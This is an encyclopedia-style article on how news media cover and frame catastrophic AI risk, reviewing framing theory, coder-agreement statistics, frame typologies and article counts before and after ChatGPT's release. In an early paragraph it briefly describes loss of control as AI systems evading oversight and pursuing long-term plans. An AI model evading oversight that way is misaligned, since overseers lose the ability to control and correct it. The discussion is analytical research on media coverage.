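# News media coverage and framing of catastrophic AI risk

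## What is being studied, and how coverage can be measured

News coverage of catastrophic AI risk consists of reports, broadcasts, interviews and opinion pieces in which journalists discuss the claim that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. "Extinction risk" refers to human extinction alone. Many of the people who make the broader claim work on AI themselves. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers in 2022, the typical respondent put a 5 percent chance on AI causing human extinction or something about as severe, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

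Near-term harms are damage that AI does now or will do soon, such as fraud, biased decisions, job loss and misinformation. The International AI Safety Report 2026, prepared with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, similarly separates risks that already cause real harm, such as scams and blackmail, from those that "remain uncertain but potentially severe", according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. Loss of control is one of the uncertain risks. It could occur if AI systems became able to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*.

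Journalists often cross this line within a single article. *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023), a post on the University of Nottingham's Making Science Public blog, reproduces a BBC list of dangers drawn from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The list includes chemical weapons, misinformation, concentrated power and human dependence on machines. A researcher who counts all four as catastrophic risk will find much more of it in the news than one who counts only mass death, loss of control and extinction.

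### Frames, agendas and effects

To frame a story, in Entman's widely cited definition (*Framing*, 1993), is to select some aspects of reality and make them more noticeable, in order to promote a view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it and what to do about it. Entman's example is American foreign news during the Cold War, in which reporters picked out civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and commended American support for the other side. A text need not do all four things, and Entman thought that omissions may matter as much as what a writer includes.

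The best-known sentence on extinction risk shows how reporters can write different stories from the same document. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. It defines a problem and loosely proposes a remedy, but names no cause. Its signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the AI labs (the companies that train the most capable systems). A reporter who stresses that the signatories are building the technology they warn about adds the cause that the statement leaves out.

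*Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection* (Sobhy, 2026), a study of French headlines from 2022 to 2025, separates the words an editor chooses ("migrants are invading" rather than "migrants are arriving") from the kinds of event an outlet repeatedly reports. An editor could describe AI in calm language and still print little except warnings, so measuring wording alone would miss part of the framing.

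Agenda-setting occurs when the amount of coverage an issue gets affects how important the public thinks it is. For example, a month of front pages about runaway AI might lead more people to name AI among their country's main problems, even if nobody has changed their mind about how dangerous it is. The idea goes back to *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), for which McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked what the government should concentrate on and compared the answers with what was emphasized in nine newspapers, magazines and news broadcasts that served the town. The correlation was 0.967. McCombs and Shaw wrote that this did not prove the effect. Voters and editors might both have been responding to the same war and riots. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press*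 (Bucchi, Neira-Mellado and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of supporting studies at more than 500.

A framing effect is a change in a reader's opinion caused by how a story is told, with its subject held constant. If two groups read about the same resignation from an AI lab, one in a version about safety and the other in a version about office politics, and the first group ends up more worried, the difference is a framing effect. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on a disease expected to kill 600 people. When a programme was described as saving 200 lives for certain, 72 percent of subjects preferred it to a gamble, compared with 22 percent when the same programme was described as letting 400 people die.

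*Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes equivalency framing, in which two versions of a text are logically the same, from emphasis framing, in which the writer gives prominence to different facts. Nearly all framing of AI in the press is emphasis framing, so readers of two versions also learn different things. The large shifts in the disease experiment, which used equivalency framing, are therefore a poor guide to how much a newspaper can sway its readers. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone.

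### How a content analysis is made

Content analysis means sorting a defined set of articles by written rules so that a researcher can count their features. Frost and Carter (2020), in *Reporting of screening and diagnostic AI*, followed the usual procedure. They took twelve months of material, from April 2019 to March 2020, in two commercial news archives. To keep the weekly rhythm of news from skewing the sample, they drew six Mondays at random, six Tuesdays and so on, 42 days in all. They searched for "AI", "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" together with terms for medical tests. The search gave 1,017 items. They threw out 431 as irrelevant and 219 as duplicates, read the rest, and after further exclusions kept 136. (The further exclusions, as printed, fall 50 short of the number needed to reach 136.)

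They then labelled each article using an existing list of eight frames for science news. One of these, "Pandora's box", covers science that runs out of control towards catastrophe. They found this frame in six articles, while benefits appeared in 135. These counts don't measure how the press treats AI in general, because the search limited the sample to medicine.

Before labelling the whole set, both researchers labelled the same 25 articles separately. This is the test of coder agreement: how often independent readers, or a reader and a language model, give an article the same label. Frost and Carter agreed 89 percent of the time, which sounds better than it is, because two people who labelled at random would also agree quite often. The statistic called kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides the result by the most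 that the coders could have gained over chance:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Kappa ranges from 0 for agreement no better than chance to 1 for perfect agreement. Frost and Carter's kappa was 0.66, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on roughly two-thirds of the labels.

The correction for chance agreement matters most for rare themes, and catastrophic risk is rare in most samples of AI news. If two coders each find five articles about extinction in a sample of 100, but none in common, they still agree on the other 90. Their raw agreement is 90 percent, but the agreement expected by chance is 90.5 percent, so kappa is about −0.05. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, call raw percentages "flawed in nearly all important respects". They also object to kappa and recommend a related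 measure, Krippendorff's alpha, which works with any number of coders and with missing data. In their worked example, an alpha of 0.76 counts as modest.

Some parts of a frame are harder to label than others. Bucchi and colleagues had two people code 30 Chilean headlines for Entman's four functions. Agreement (alpha) was 0.84 for the problem and 0.79 for its cause, but 0.68 for the moral judgement and 0.67 for the remedy. The sample is small, but the order is what one would expect, since writers usually state a problem outright and imply the judgement.

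Researchers increasingly use language models to label coverage, which makes it possible to study hundreds of thousands of items. These labels can be unreliable for threat framing, the category that matters most here. In Sobhy's study, two independent readers reached a kappa of only 0.613 on whether a French headline presented something as a threat. A panel of three language models caught 86 percent of the headlines that the readers had marked as threats, but the readers confirmed only 42 percent of the models' threat labels, so the models labelled about twice as many headlines as threats as the readers did. Sobhy set stricter thresholds for the classifier that labelled the full set of 902,111 headlines, partly to correct this inflation. Kunjar and colleagues, working with 3,314 American articles on the 2022 mpox epidemic, found that trained human coders consistently did better than the models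 of the time, and that some human checking was always necessary. Newer models may well have closed part of that gap, but a count of "alarming" AI stories based on a model's labels still needs to be checked against a human-labelled sample before its level means much.

### What the search term does

Before any of this, researchers have to choose their search terms, a decision that published papers often cover in a single line. Nerlich's post, for example, describes a search of Nexis, a large newspaper archive, on 8 June 2023 for items containing "existential risk" together with "AI" or "artificial intelligence". She found just over 2,000 in English since 2005, and about 200 in British newspapers, the earliest from 2007.

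Nerlich did not count items on "AI" alone, but the Chilean study gives an idea of how many more a broader search finds. Bucchi and colleagues required only that "AI" or "artificial intelligence" appear in the headline, and found 1,466 items in six outlets up to October 2024. That is seven times what a search for "existential risk" found in the whole British press over sixteen years, though the ratio itself is not meaningful because the countries and end dates differ. To work out what share of AI news concerns catastrophe, a researcher needs the broader search, since every article found by searching for "existential risk" mentions it. The narrower search can only be used to follow the phrase over time and see who uses it.

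The May 2023 statement uses the word "extinction", so the narrow search would also miss a report that quoted it without using the phrase "existential risk". Nerlich notes that the BBC's summary was not in her collection, though this may be because she only included newspapers. The search also counts an article that dismisses existential risk from AI the same as one that asserts it.

Even a careful researcher may not choose the right keywords. King, Lam and Roberts, in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text* (2017), asked 43 people, mostly politics students, to list keywords that would pick out posts about the American health care law known as Obamacare. The participants listed 149 different words, two-thirds of which only one person thought of, and no two lists matched. In a parallel task on the Boston Marathon bombings, the average tone of the posts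 ranged from negative to positive depending on whose list the researchers used. Barberá, Boydstun and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Text Classification of News Articles*, found that two reasonable ways of selecting *New York Times* articles on the economy gave "radically different corpora". They favour keywords over an archive's own subject categories. Archives can also be incomplete. *How to get rid of the Noise in the Corpus* points out that articles by freelance writers can disappear from them when copyright terms change. Two studies may therefore disagree about how alarmed the press is because they counted different articles.

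### Turning points in the coverage

Worry about losing control of AI is older than any of the events below. The computer scientists Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz found it growing in a study of 30 years of *New York Times* articles, which *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) summarises. Nerlich's count of English-language news items on AI and existential risk starts to climb around 2017. Five moments recur in the research and reporting on the subject:

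- **2014 and 2015.** The physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom warn in public that AI could threaten humanity.
- **November 2022.** OpenAI releases the chatbot ChatGPT, and the volume of AI news rises steeply.
- **May 2023.** The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement, two months after an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training certain AI systems.
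- **November 2023.** OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returns within days.
- **September 2026.** Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigns with a public warning, and two senior colleagues who are staying at the company back parts of it.

Most published article counts stop in 2024. They include the first four of these moments but miss the last one and the rest of its year, which had some of the heaviest coverage so far.

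### Kinds of evidence

Different questions about news coverage of AI risk require different research methods. Researchers can't learn how readers interpreted articles by counting them, or what newspapers usually print by running experiments on readers. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) calculates what share of each country's articles deals with each type of AI risk. These figures can establish that countries differ, but explaining why requires other evidence. Financial records can show that a news organisation has an interest in an AI lab's success, but not whether any editor acted on it.

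| Evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Close reading of selected articles | Which frames do journalists use, and how do they build them? |
| Counts of articles | How much coverage is there, and what share concerns catastrophic risk? |
| Comparisons between countries and political leanings | Where do editors give the subject more room, or a different frame? |
| Counts of quoted sources | Whom do reporters quote, and how many of those people build, sell or fund AI? |
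| Studies of pictures and wording | How often do editors and writers make software look or sound like a person? |
| Reconstructions of single events | What set off a burst of stories, and how did reporters' accounts change? |
| Editorials | What do newspapers argue for in their own name? |
| Financial records | Which news organisations take money from AI companies or from funders with a stake in the debate? |
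| Press criticism | What do journalists and scholars think reporters get wrong? |
| Experiments | Does one version of a story change opinions more than another? |
| Surveys | What do people believe about the risk, and do their beliefs move with the coverage? |

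## Close reading: the main frames in AI news

In a close reading, a researcher reads whole articles to see how each writer frames the subject. Most of the readings described here cover articles published before 2024. Researchers name their categories differently, but much of what they describe fits into five broad frames.

| Frame | Problem | Cause | Implied remedy | What tends to be left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
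| Hype or progress | People and firms are slow to benefit from AI | Caution, or a lack of skills and money | Invest in AI and adopt it | Who bears the costs, and whether the product works |
| Doom | AI may escape control and kill people on a vast scale | The growing power of the technology | Slow down, regulate or stop | How likely this is, and who is choosing to build it |
| Corporate drama | Executives fight, or act against their own words | Ambition, money and rivalry | Replace the leaders or supervise them | Whether the danger they argue about is real |
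| Science | Nobody knows how large the risk is | Gaps in the evidence | More research and testing | Commercial pressure, and decisions that cannot wait |
| Competition | A rival firm or country may get ahead | The rival's speed | Go faster, or agree on shared limits | Dangers that remain whoever wins |

Hype is language that exaggerates what a technology will do, usually accompanied by a rise in coverage. *AI Hype Through an African Lens* (2026) examines a form of hype in African online news in which writers present AI as an economic and technological imperative. If writers treat slow adoption as the main danger, they leave little room for dangers from AI itself.

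Writers can use the competition frame to argue that one side should win the AI race or that all sides should slow down. The frame can also be about values. German journalists have set "European values" against competition from the United States and China, according to *AI hype in journalism*, a summary of an editorial in the journal *Digital Journalism*.

The corporate drama frame includes stories about who controls an AI lab. It is probably the least useful of the five frames for a reader who wants to know whether AI could cause a catastrophe, because the writer treats a warning mainly as a clue to the motives of whoever gave it.

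### One statement, five stories

The Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk on Tuesday, 30 May 2023. The headlines and opening lines below are invented, but a reporter could have written any of them that day without getting a fact wrong.

- **Hype or progress (constructed):** "AI is advancing so fast that even its makers want safeguards." *Software that already writes essays and computer code is improving so quickly that the people who build it want the world to take its dangers as seriously as nuclear war.*
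- **Doom (constructed):** "AI could wipe out humanity, experts warn." *Artificial intelligence could drive humans to extinction and should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, experts said on Tuesday.*
- **Corporate drama (constructed):** "Altman signs extinction warning about the technology he sells." *Six months after his company released ChatGPT, Sam Altman joined the heads of two rival firms on Tuesday in warning that AI could end human life.*
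- **Science (constructed):** "Could AI cause human extinction? Researchers have little to go on." *A one-sentence warning published on Tuesday gives no estimate of the danger, but in a survey last year the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something about as severe at 5 percent.*
- **Competition (constructed):** "AI rivals agree on extinction risk, but not on slowing down." *The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which are competing to build the most capable systems, signed a joint warning on Tuesday that commits none of them to a pause.*

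The doom version calls the signatories "experts" without saying that some of them run the companies building the technology. The progress version uses their warning to promote the product. The doom version may also promote it if the companies' claims are inflated, which press critics call criti-hype. Only the science version indicates how likely extinction is, and only the competition version raises the question of whether the signatories will change what they do.

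### Why the published typologies do not match

In *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia*, Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen (2022) read 1,039 articles on AI and automation that *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* published between 1985 and 2020. They took roughly every tenth article from a cleaned set of 10,089. They marked 1,937 passages that contained causes, consequences, solutions, moral judgements or striking metaphors, and grouped them until patterns emerged. Only 76 articles had no frame, and most of those were plain business updates.

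Cools and colleagues identified ten frames on a scale from utopian to dystopian. The most utopian is "Gate to heaven", in which machines free people from work. Three milder positive frames follow, including "Helping hand", in which AI is a useful tool. "Uncertainty" and "Ethics" are in the middle. The negative frames are "Conflict", "Shortcoming" (the machine makes mistakes), "Kasparov syndrome" (AI may come to overrule people) and "Frankenstein monster" (it has already taken control). "Helping hand", "Shortcoming" and "Conflict" were the most common. The researchers judged the coverage more positive than negative overall, with a darker period that lasted until the end of the 1990s.

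The examples at the dystopian end of the scale are mostly about work, although the labels suggest catastrophe. Cools and colleagues illustrate "Frankenstein monster" with an algorithm that takes over jobs, and "Kasparov syndrome" with job losses in a parcel department. An article about layoffs and one about human extinction could therefore get the same label. The scale roughly measures whether a story presents AI as mainly beneficial or mainly harmful, so counting dystopian articles would be a poor way to estimate how much the two newspapers wrote about catastrophic risk.

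Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, let a computer do the grouping. They collected 3,098 articles from about a decade of *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and the technology outlets *Wired* and *Gizmodo*. Their program gave each word in an article a weight, which in its standard form is

weight = (uses of the word in the article) × log(number of articles / number of articles that contain the word)

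A word that appears in every article gets a weight of zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. A word that one article uses often and few others use gets a high weight. The program then grouped articles with similar weighted words into clusters, and Nguyen and Hekman worked out a frame for each cluster from its most prevalent words. This method finds frames without close reading and works best where a frame has its own vocabulary. Articles about hospitals share many words whether their writers admire medical AI or fear it, so the clusters tend to group articles by subject.

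Nguyen and Hekman also used a word list to find references to four kinds of risk: surveillance, biased data, cyber-war and cyber-crime, and "information disorder" such as deepfakes. They note that the list is not exhaustive. It has no category for loss of control or extinction, so an article on either would count as risk coverage only if it also mentioned one of the four listed risks.

They found that news about AI became more critical over time, while Cools and colleagues found that it became more utopian after the 1990s. Both could be right, since the periods differ, *The New York Times* is the only outlet in both samples, and Cools and colleagues also saw more attention to moral dilemmas between 2015 and 2020. Neither trend shows whether warnings of catastrophe became more common.

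Other researchers have categorized the coverage differently. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) recorded topics, frames, risks and benefits separately in five newspapers from 2009 to 2018. *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* (2026) identifies six narratives in English and Spanish news, including AI against humans and technology as business. *Framing Generative AI* (2026) sorts American coverage by the area of life affected and by whom journalists hold responsible. *Robots vs algorithms* (2022) separates prophecy about robots from criticism of algorithms. Of these schemes, it comes closest to the distinction between catastrophic risk and near-term harms.

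These typologies do not match because the researchers sorted different things. Cools and colleagues would probably put a report on the extinction statement under one of their two darkest frames. Nguyen and Hekman's program might group it with company news or with regulation, depending on which words the reporter used most. In *Framing Generative AI*, its category would depend partly on whether the reporter held companies or governments responsible. None of these labels is wrong, but readers cannot add them up across studies or treat a difference between studies as a change in the news.

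### Inevitability and drama in three newspapers

João Magalhães and Rik Smit looked for what optimistic and pessimistic writers have in common, which a scale from utopia to dystopia would miss. They examined AI coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. The period includes the release of ChatGPT, the open letter calling for a pause and the extinction statement, but ends two months before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman.

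Magalhães and Smit call the recurring pattern "open-ended technological inevitability". Writers in all three newspapers took for granted that AI would greatly affect society, but left open how. The coverage presented governments, companies, experts and citizens as rivals struggling over AI's direction. Hype and doom both fit this pattern, since a writer can expect either abundance or ruin from a technology that nobody can stop.

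The assumption that AI is coming anyway narrows the choice of remedies for catastrophic risk. People can still argue about safeguards, but a proposal not to build the most dangerous systems looks naive. The newspapers also compared AI with nuclear weapons and the effects of climate change. These comparisons express fear, but they could equally suggest that governments can restrain something dangerous, since they have negotiated treaties on both.

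Magalhães and Smit describe such coverage as a "mediated technological drama", in which journalists are both actors and narrators. This is broader than the corporate drama frame, because an article about a new law can be part of a technological drama without any quarrel between executives. *(Un)Stable Diffusions* (2024), a special issue of the *Journal of Digital Social Research*, includes related articles that treat the Go-playing program AlphaGo as technological drama and British and Canadian AI policymaking as drama. Hong's *Strategic misrecognition and speculative rituals in generative AI* (2024), in the same journal, argues that contests, demonstrations and product launches mainly serve to legitimise new machines and their owners. A reporter who covers a launch as an event helps to stage it, even in a sceptical article.

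Magalhães says the research "pushes back" against the claim that journalists have systematically hyped AI. But he also says that they have "ended up serving the interests of Big Tech" by presenting AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance.

Magalhães's reading of the coverage is more convincing than his accusation that newspapers shut out the alternative. He grants that the companies have the power to push AI into people's lives in ways that are hard to avoid, so a reporter who describes AI as hard to avoid may be accurate. Showing that newspapers had shut out the alternative would require knowing how they treated people who proposed stopping, beginning with those who signed the pause letter. The *Guardian* has since printed the opposite view, in a July 2025 column headlined *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power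 to change course*. One column doesn't refute a pattern across three newspapers, but it shows that the assumption can be challenged in print.

Other studies give mixed support. *Disappointment or hype*, a content analysis of three American dailies, also found a mostly cautious tone. *Journalistic Coverage of Artificial Intelligence*, based on 104 articles in *Folha de S.Paulo* and its competitor *O Globo*, found superficial coverage with little diversity of opinion. That is hard to reconcile with the finding of a lively struggle among many parties in *Folha*, unless the two studies used quite different articles.

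### Five functions of hype

*Technological Hype and AI in Journalism* (Lewis, Zamith and Bunquin, 2025) cites Magalhães and Smit's study as evidence that journalists do sustain hype. The disagreement is partly about what "hype" means. Magalhães and Smit seem to use it to mean amplifying AI's promises. Lewis and colleagues describe it as a wave of rising expectations that changes what people do in the present, and they say journalists sustain it less by praising AI than by failing to cover it critically. By that definition, a story about extinction can also be hype, because it raises expectations of how powerful AI will become. The 18 Chinese journalists interviewed for *Navigating the AI Hype* (Kuai, 2025) rejected the term "media hype".

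Lewis and colleagues use a grid to classify what hype does for journalism. One axis separates effects within the profession from effects on the wider public, and the other separates symbolic effects, such as reputation, from material ones, such as money and staff.

| | Symbolic | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Within journalism | **Attentional:** people gain status by championing AI or by resisting it | **Orientational:** managers decide where to put scarce money and staff |
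| Towards the public | **Signalling:** reporters tell audiences how much to hope or fear, and publishers present themselves as modern | **Mobilizing:** publishers sign deals with AI companies, and unions bargain for protection |

The remaining function, the reflexive one, applies across all four others. AI makes journalists reconsider what their own work is for. The Associated Press provides an example of the orientational function: staff found it easier to justify and get resources for a project once they had called it an "AI project".

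Signalling bears most directly on catastrophic risk, since it includes the framing of news stories. The other functions suggest why a news organisation might have its own reasons to treat AI as momentous, whatever its reporters believe about extinction. But the article is a commentary that organises other people's findings, and its categories are hard to test because journalists who promote AI and those who reject it can both be examples of the attentional function.

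### How far to trust a close reading

A small sample can easily miss a rare frame. If one article in a hundred were mainly about catastrophic risk, a random sample of 104 articles, the number in the Brazilian study, would have about a 35 percent chance of containing none (0.99^104). Cools and colleagues' sample of 1,039 articles would contain about ten, too few to show a trend over the 36 years it covers.

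An article can also contain several frames. Cools and colleagues marked nearly two passages per article on average. A long report on the extinction statement could open with doom, turn to the rivalry between the signatories and end with a scientist who doubts the whole idea. If a reader must choose one label, the choice may depend on whether the headline, the opening or the conclusion seems most important. Recording every frame avoids this choice, but it gives a passing mention the same weight as the main theme unless the reader also notes how prominent each frame is.

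The more serious problem is that readers may find the categories they brought with them. Cools and colleagues built their frames from the articles instead of starting with a fixed list, which should help. But they looked from the start at whether each passage was utopian or dystopian, so it is not surprising that their frames divide the same way. They also analysed the articles they read first more thoroughly, which gave those articles more influence over the categories. They report no figure for coder agreement, so there is no way to tell whether another reader would have separated "Kasparov syndrome" from "Frankenstein monster" in the same places.

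A fair test of the frames would be to have readers who had no part in devising them label new articles using the written definitions. Bucchi and colleagues' test on Chilean headlines suggests that these readers would disagree most about the moral judgement and the remedy. Inevitability may be even harder to label, because a reader has to notice that a writer never considers the possibility of stopping.

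## Counts of articles before and after ChatGPT

Researchers who count features across thousands of articles have to choose ones that a program or a quick reader can recognise, such as the word "warning" or the tone of a headline. The best-documented counts compare the months before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They all show that AI news multiplied, but they differ on how much more negative it became. None was designed to measure coverage of catastrophic risk, although one includes some relevant figures.

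### Coverage before ChatGPT

News coverage of AI was growing well before ChatGPT appeared. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, review earlier research and date the start of this growth to between 2014 and 2016. In one study they cite, about 40 percent of mentions of AI between 1991 and 2018 came from the final year.

Most of this coverage was favourable. Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 studies and found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing", according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. *Disappointment or hype* is an exception. The older studies also rely heavily on *The New York Times*, the main source for six of the most comprehensive ones, and contain little about the free websites where many people get their news.

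### Eighteen free news sites

Ryazanov and colleagues took a list of the 25 most visited English-language news sites and kept the 18 that didn't require a subscription. Eight were American, five British and five Indian. The list includes the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and *The Times of India*. They searched Google for "AI", "ChatGPT" and "machine learning" on each site, from 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023, and got 15,539 results. After they removed duplicates, articles in other languages and pages that did not mention AI in the text, 5,846 articles about AI remained.

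The average number of articles per month rose a little over sixfold, from 132 before the launch to 842 after it. The study's abstract says that media attention rose "tenfold", which is about the growth on the Indian sites but too high for the sample as a whole. Even sixfold may be slightly too high, because Google may favour recent articles and the researchers collected theirs at the end of the period.

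The researchers then extracted the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI and used a program to label the semantic frames in them. A semantic frame is a type of situation that a word brings to mind, along with the people and things involved, and is different from a frame in Entman's sense. The word "warn", for instance, brings to mind a speaker and a topic, so in a sentence about artists warning against AI-generated images, the program would label the artists as the speaker and the images as the topic. It found about 420,000 semantic frames.

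Nineteen of the more common types of semantic frame concerned danger, including risk, weapons, theft, killing and catastrophe. The share of articles with at least one of them rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent after ChatGPT's release. Warnings increased the most, tripling their share of all semantic frames. The share for risky situations rose by 87 percent, while the share for ordinary problems fell by 39 percent.

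### Volume and tone

These figures make it possible to estimate how much of the increase in alarming coverage came from a change in tone and how much from the greater volume of AI news:

danger articles per month = articles per month × share with danger language

- Before: 132 × 0.377 ≈ 50
- After: 842 × 0.448 ≈ 377

If the share had stayed at 37.7 percent, the extra volume would have raised the number to about 317. The extra volume therefore accounts for roughly 82 percent of the increase, and the higher share accounts for the rest.

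Some of the remaining 18 percent may not reflect a change in tone either. The average article mentioned AI 8.8 times before the launch and 11.8 times after it, so later articles had more chances to include a danger word. The mix of sites also changed, with only about 1 percent of the Fox News articles in the sample coming from the first six months. If Fox News writes about AI in a darker tone than the BBC, the new mix would raise the overall share even if no outlet had changed its tone.

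The calculation understates the change in another respect. A danger word can appear in a sentence about AI preventing harm, for example by detecting a cyberattack. To measure this, two of the researchers independently read 200 sentences with danger language from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones. The other's figures were 31 and 67.5 percent. They agreed on about four sentences in five, with a kappa of 0.68 for the first period and 0.64 for the second.

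Danger language also rose from 1.76 to 2.19 percent of all semantic frames in what the sites wrote about AI. Unlike the share of articles, this measure does not rise merely because articles get longer. Multiplying the two changes suggests that sentences presenting AI as a danger took up two to three times as much of the text about AI as before. That is a considerable change in tone, but the amount of text about AI grew more than sevenfold over the same period, so volume was still the larger factor.

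People who read only articles about AI would have found them darker than before, while people who read the news in general would have noticed mainly that AI, and therefore its dangers, came up far more often. The increase in frequency is the change that matters for agenda-setting.

### Which dangers increased

The two coders also sorted the sentences by type of danger. Each cell below gives the first coder's count and then the second's, out of 200 sentences.

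| Role of AI in the sentence | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| **Source of danger, all types** | 70 / 62 | 128 / 135 |
| Unspecified or broad danger | 26 / 32 | 56 / 61 |
| Existential risk, such as extinction | 23 / 21 | 33 / 35 |
| Crime and cheating | 9 / 4 | 17 / 16 |
| Job loss | 6 / 5 | 11 / 16 |
| Specific reported cases | 6 / 0 | 11 / 7 |
| **Protection against danger** | 56 / 58 | 35 / 29 |
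| **Neutral or unclear** | 74 / 80 | 37 / 36 |

Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the darker tone largely to worries about fraud and other misuse, and secondarily to unspecified threats, but their own counts suggest the reverse order. Unspecified dangers account for 52 percent of the increase one coder recorded and 40 percent of the increase the other recorded, while crime and cheating account for about 15 percent. Sentences about existential risk started from a higher number than those about crime and increased by slightly more.

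The headline result is that sentences in which AI was the source of danger roughly doubled. But the share of those sentences about existential risk fell from about a third to about a quarter, so the result doesn't mean that coverage of extinction doubled. The first coder's count of existential risk sentences rose from 23 to 33, which could easily be chance with only 200 sentences per period.

Two other measures show a similar pattern. The share of articles mentioning artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people) stayed at about 1.9 percent after the launch, although the number rose from 15 to 100. The semantic frame for catastrophes appeared 65 times before the launch and 442 times after, when it made up a slightly smaller share of the total. Together, these figures suggest that coverage of extinction and similar dangers grew about as fast as AI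 news as a whole, or somewhat faster, while vague alarm grew much faster.

The coders classified single sentences, so a sentence saying that experts had warned about "the risks of AI" would probably count as unspecified even if the rest of the article was about extinction. Some of the growth in vague alarm may therefore be coverage of catastrophic risk that the method could not identify. Settling the question would require reading the full articles.

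### Human-like wording

Ryazanov and colleagues found that journalists described AI in human terms, as thinking, believing, speaking or answering, in 3.2 percent of sentences about AI before ChatGPT's release and 2.3 percent after it. The number of such sentences still rose, from 190 to 1,011.

Much of the decline came from stories about what AI "thinks" a celebrity will look like in old age, which many websites ran in the summer of 2022. Such stories accounted for more than a fifth of the sentences that described AI as human-like before ChatGPT's launch and less than a tenth afterwards. Descriptions of AI as communicating, as in "the AI said", became much more common. One coder's count rose from 11 of 190 sentences to 40 of 200, and the other's from 19 to 53.

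The coders agreed less about wording that likened AI to people than about danger, with a kappa of only 0.43 for the later period. One coder, a computer scientist, tended to treat phrases such as "machine learning" as established technical terms, while the other, a social scientist, more often saw a comparison with people. The search also missed human names and pronouns, such as "she" for a chatbot.

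### Why studies of headlines disagree

Roe and Perkins (2023), in *What they're not telling you about ChatGPT*, found more negative coverage in the British press. They collected 671 headlines about AI from 1 January to 30 May 2023 and sorted them into themes they developed while reading. The largest theme, "impending danger", covered 37 percent of the headlines. Another 26 percent explained a product or reported an update, 13 percent described something useful that AI could do, and 11 percent described its mistakes or misuse.

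The "impending danger" category is broad, including both a *Daily Mail* headline about AI putting a quarter of jobs at risk and one in *The Independent* about Elon Musk's warning of "annihilation". The 37 percent is therefore an upper limit for headlines about catastrophic risk, and the true share is probably much lower. The study includes no headlines from before ChatGPT's launch, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made headlines darker. The number of headlines rose from 38 in January to 195 in May, which is a fivefold increase, as stated in the results section, although the conclusion gives it as threefold.

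*An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024) compares headlines from before and after ChatGPT's launch. It covers 1,682 headlines published from June 2022 to May 2023 in ten newspapers, one national and one regional from each of Britain, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. The number of headlines rose about fivefold, from 273 in the first six months to 1,409 in the second. Negative headlines became more common, but positive ones outnumbered them both before and after the launch.

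This seems to contradict the British study, in which headlines about danger far outnumbered positive ones. The results differ partly because the studies covered different newspapers and labeled headlines differently. Sanguinetti and Palomo used a program that sorted headlines by positive or negative emotion, while Roe and Perkins put product news in its own category. A headline about a new search engine feature might count as positive in one study and informative in the other. Sanguinetti and Palomo themselves put little trust in automatic sentiment scores, citing a headline about AI detecting breast cancer in the poorest women, which a reader could find hopeful or sad.

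Their alternative is an index of "AI anxiety", meant to capture how far a headline presents AI as an alien force outside human control. It combines nine features, some about content, such as whether AI performs the action or the headline mentions a danger, and some about style, such as question marks, the future tense, pronouns and easy words. A headline that names few people or places also scores higher. The researchers used principal component analysis, which condenses variables that tend to vary together into a few scores, and converted the total to a scale from 0 to 10.

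The index rose by 10.6 percent overall after ChatGPT. It fell by 6.8 percent in the national newspapers but rose by 61.4 percent in the regional ones. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that regional newsrooms with little experience of the subject were less prepared to cover it in a balanced way.

The regional figure overstates how much the newspapers' tone changed. The Spanish regional newspaper *La Voz de Galicia* had the lowest anxiety score of the ten, and the published growth rates imply that its share of the regional headlines fell from about three-quarters before ChatGPT to about a third afterwards. That shift would have raised the regional average even if every newspaper had kept the same tone. The index also rose at the individual papers, but by less: 16 percent at the *Manchester Evening News*, 19 percent at the *Münchner Merkur*, 50 percent at the *San Francisco Chronicle* and 59 percent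 at *La Voz*.

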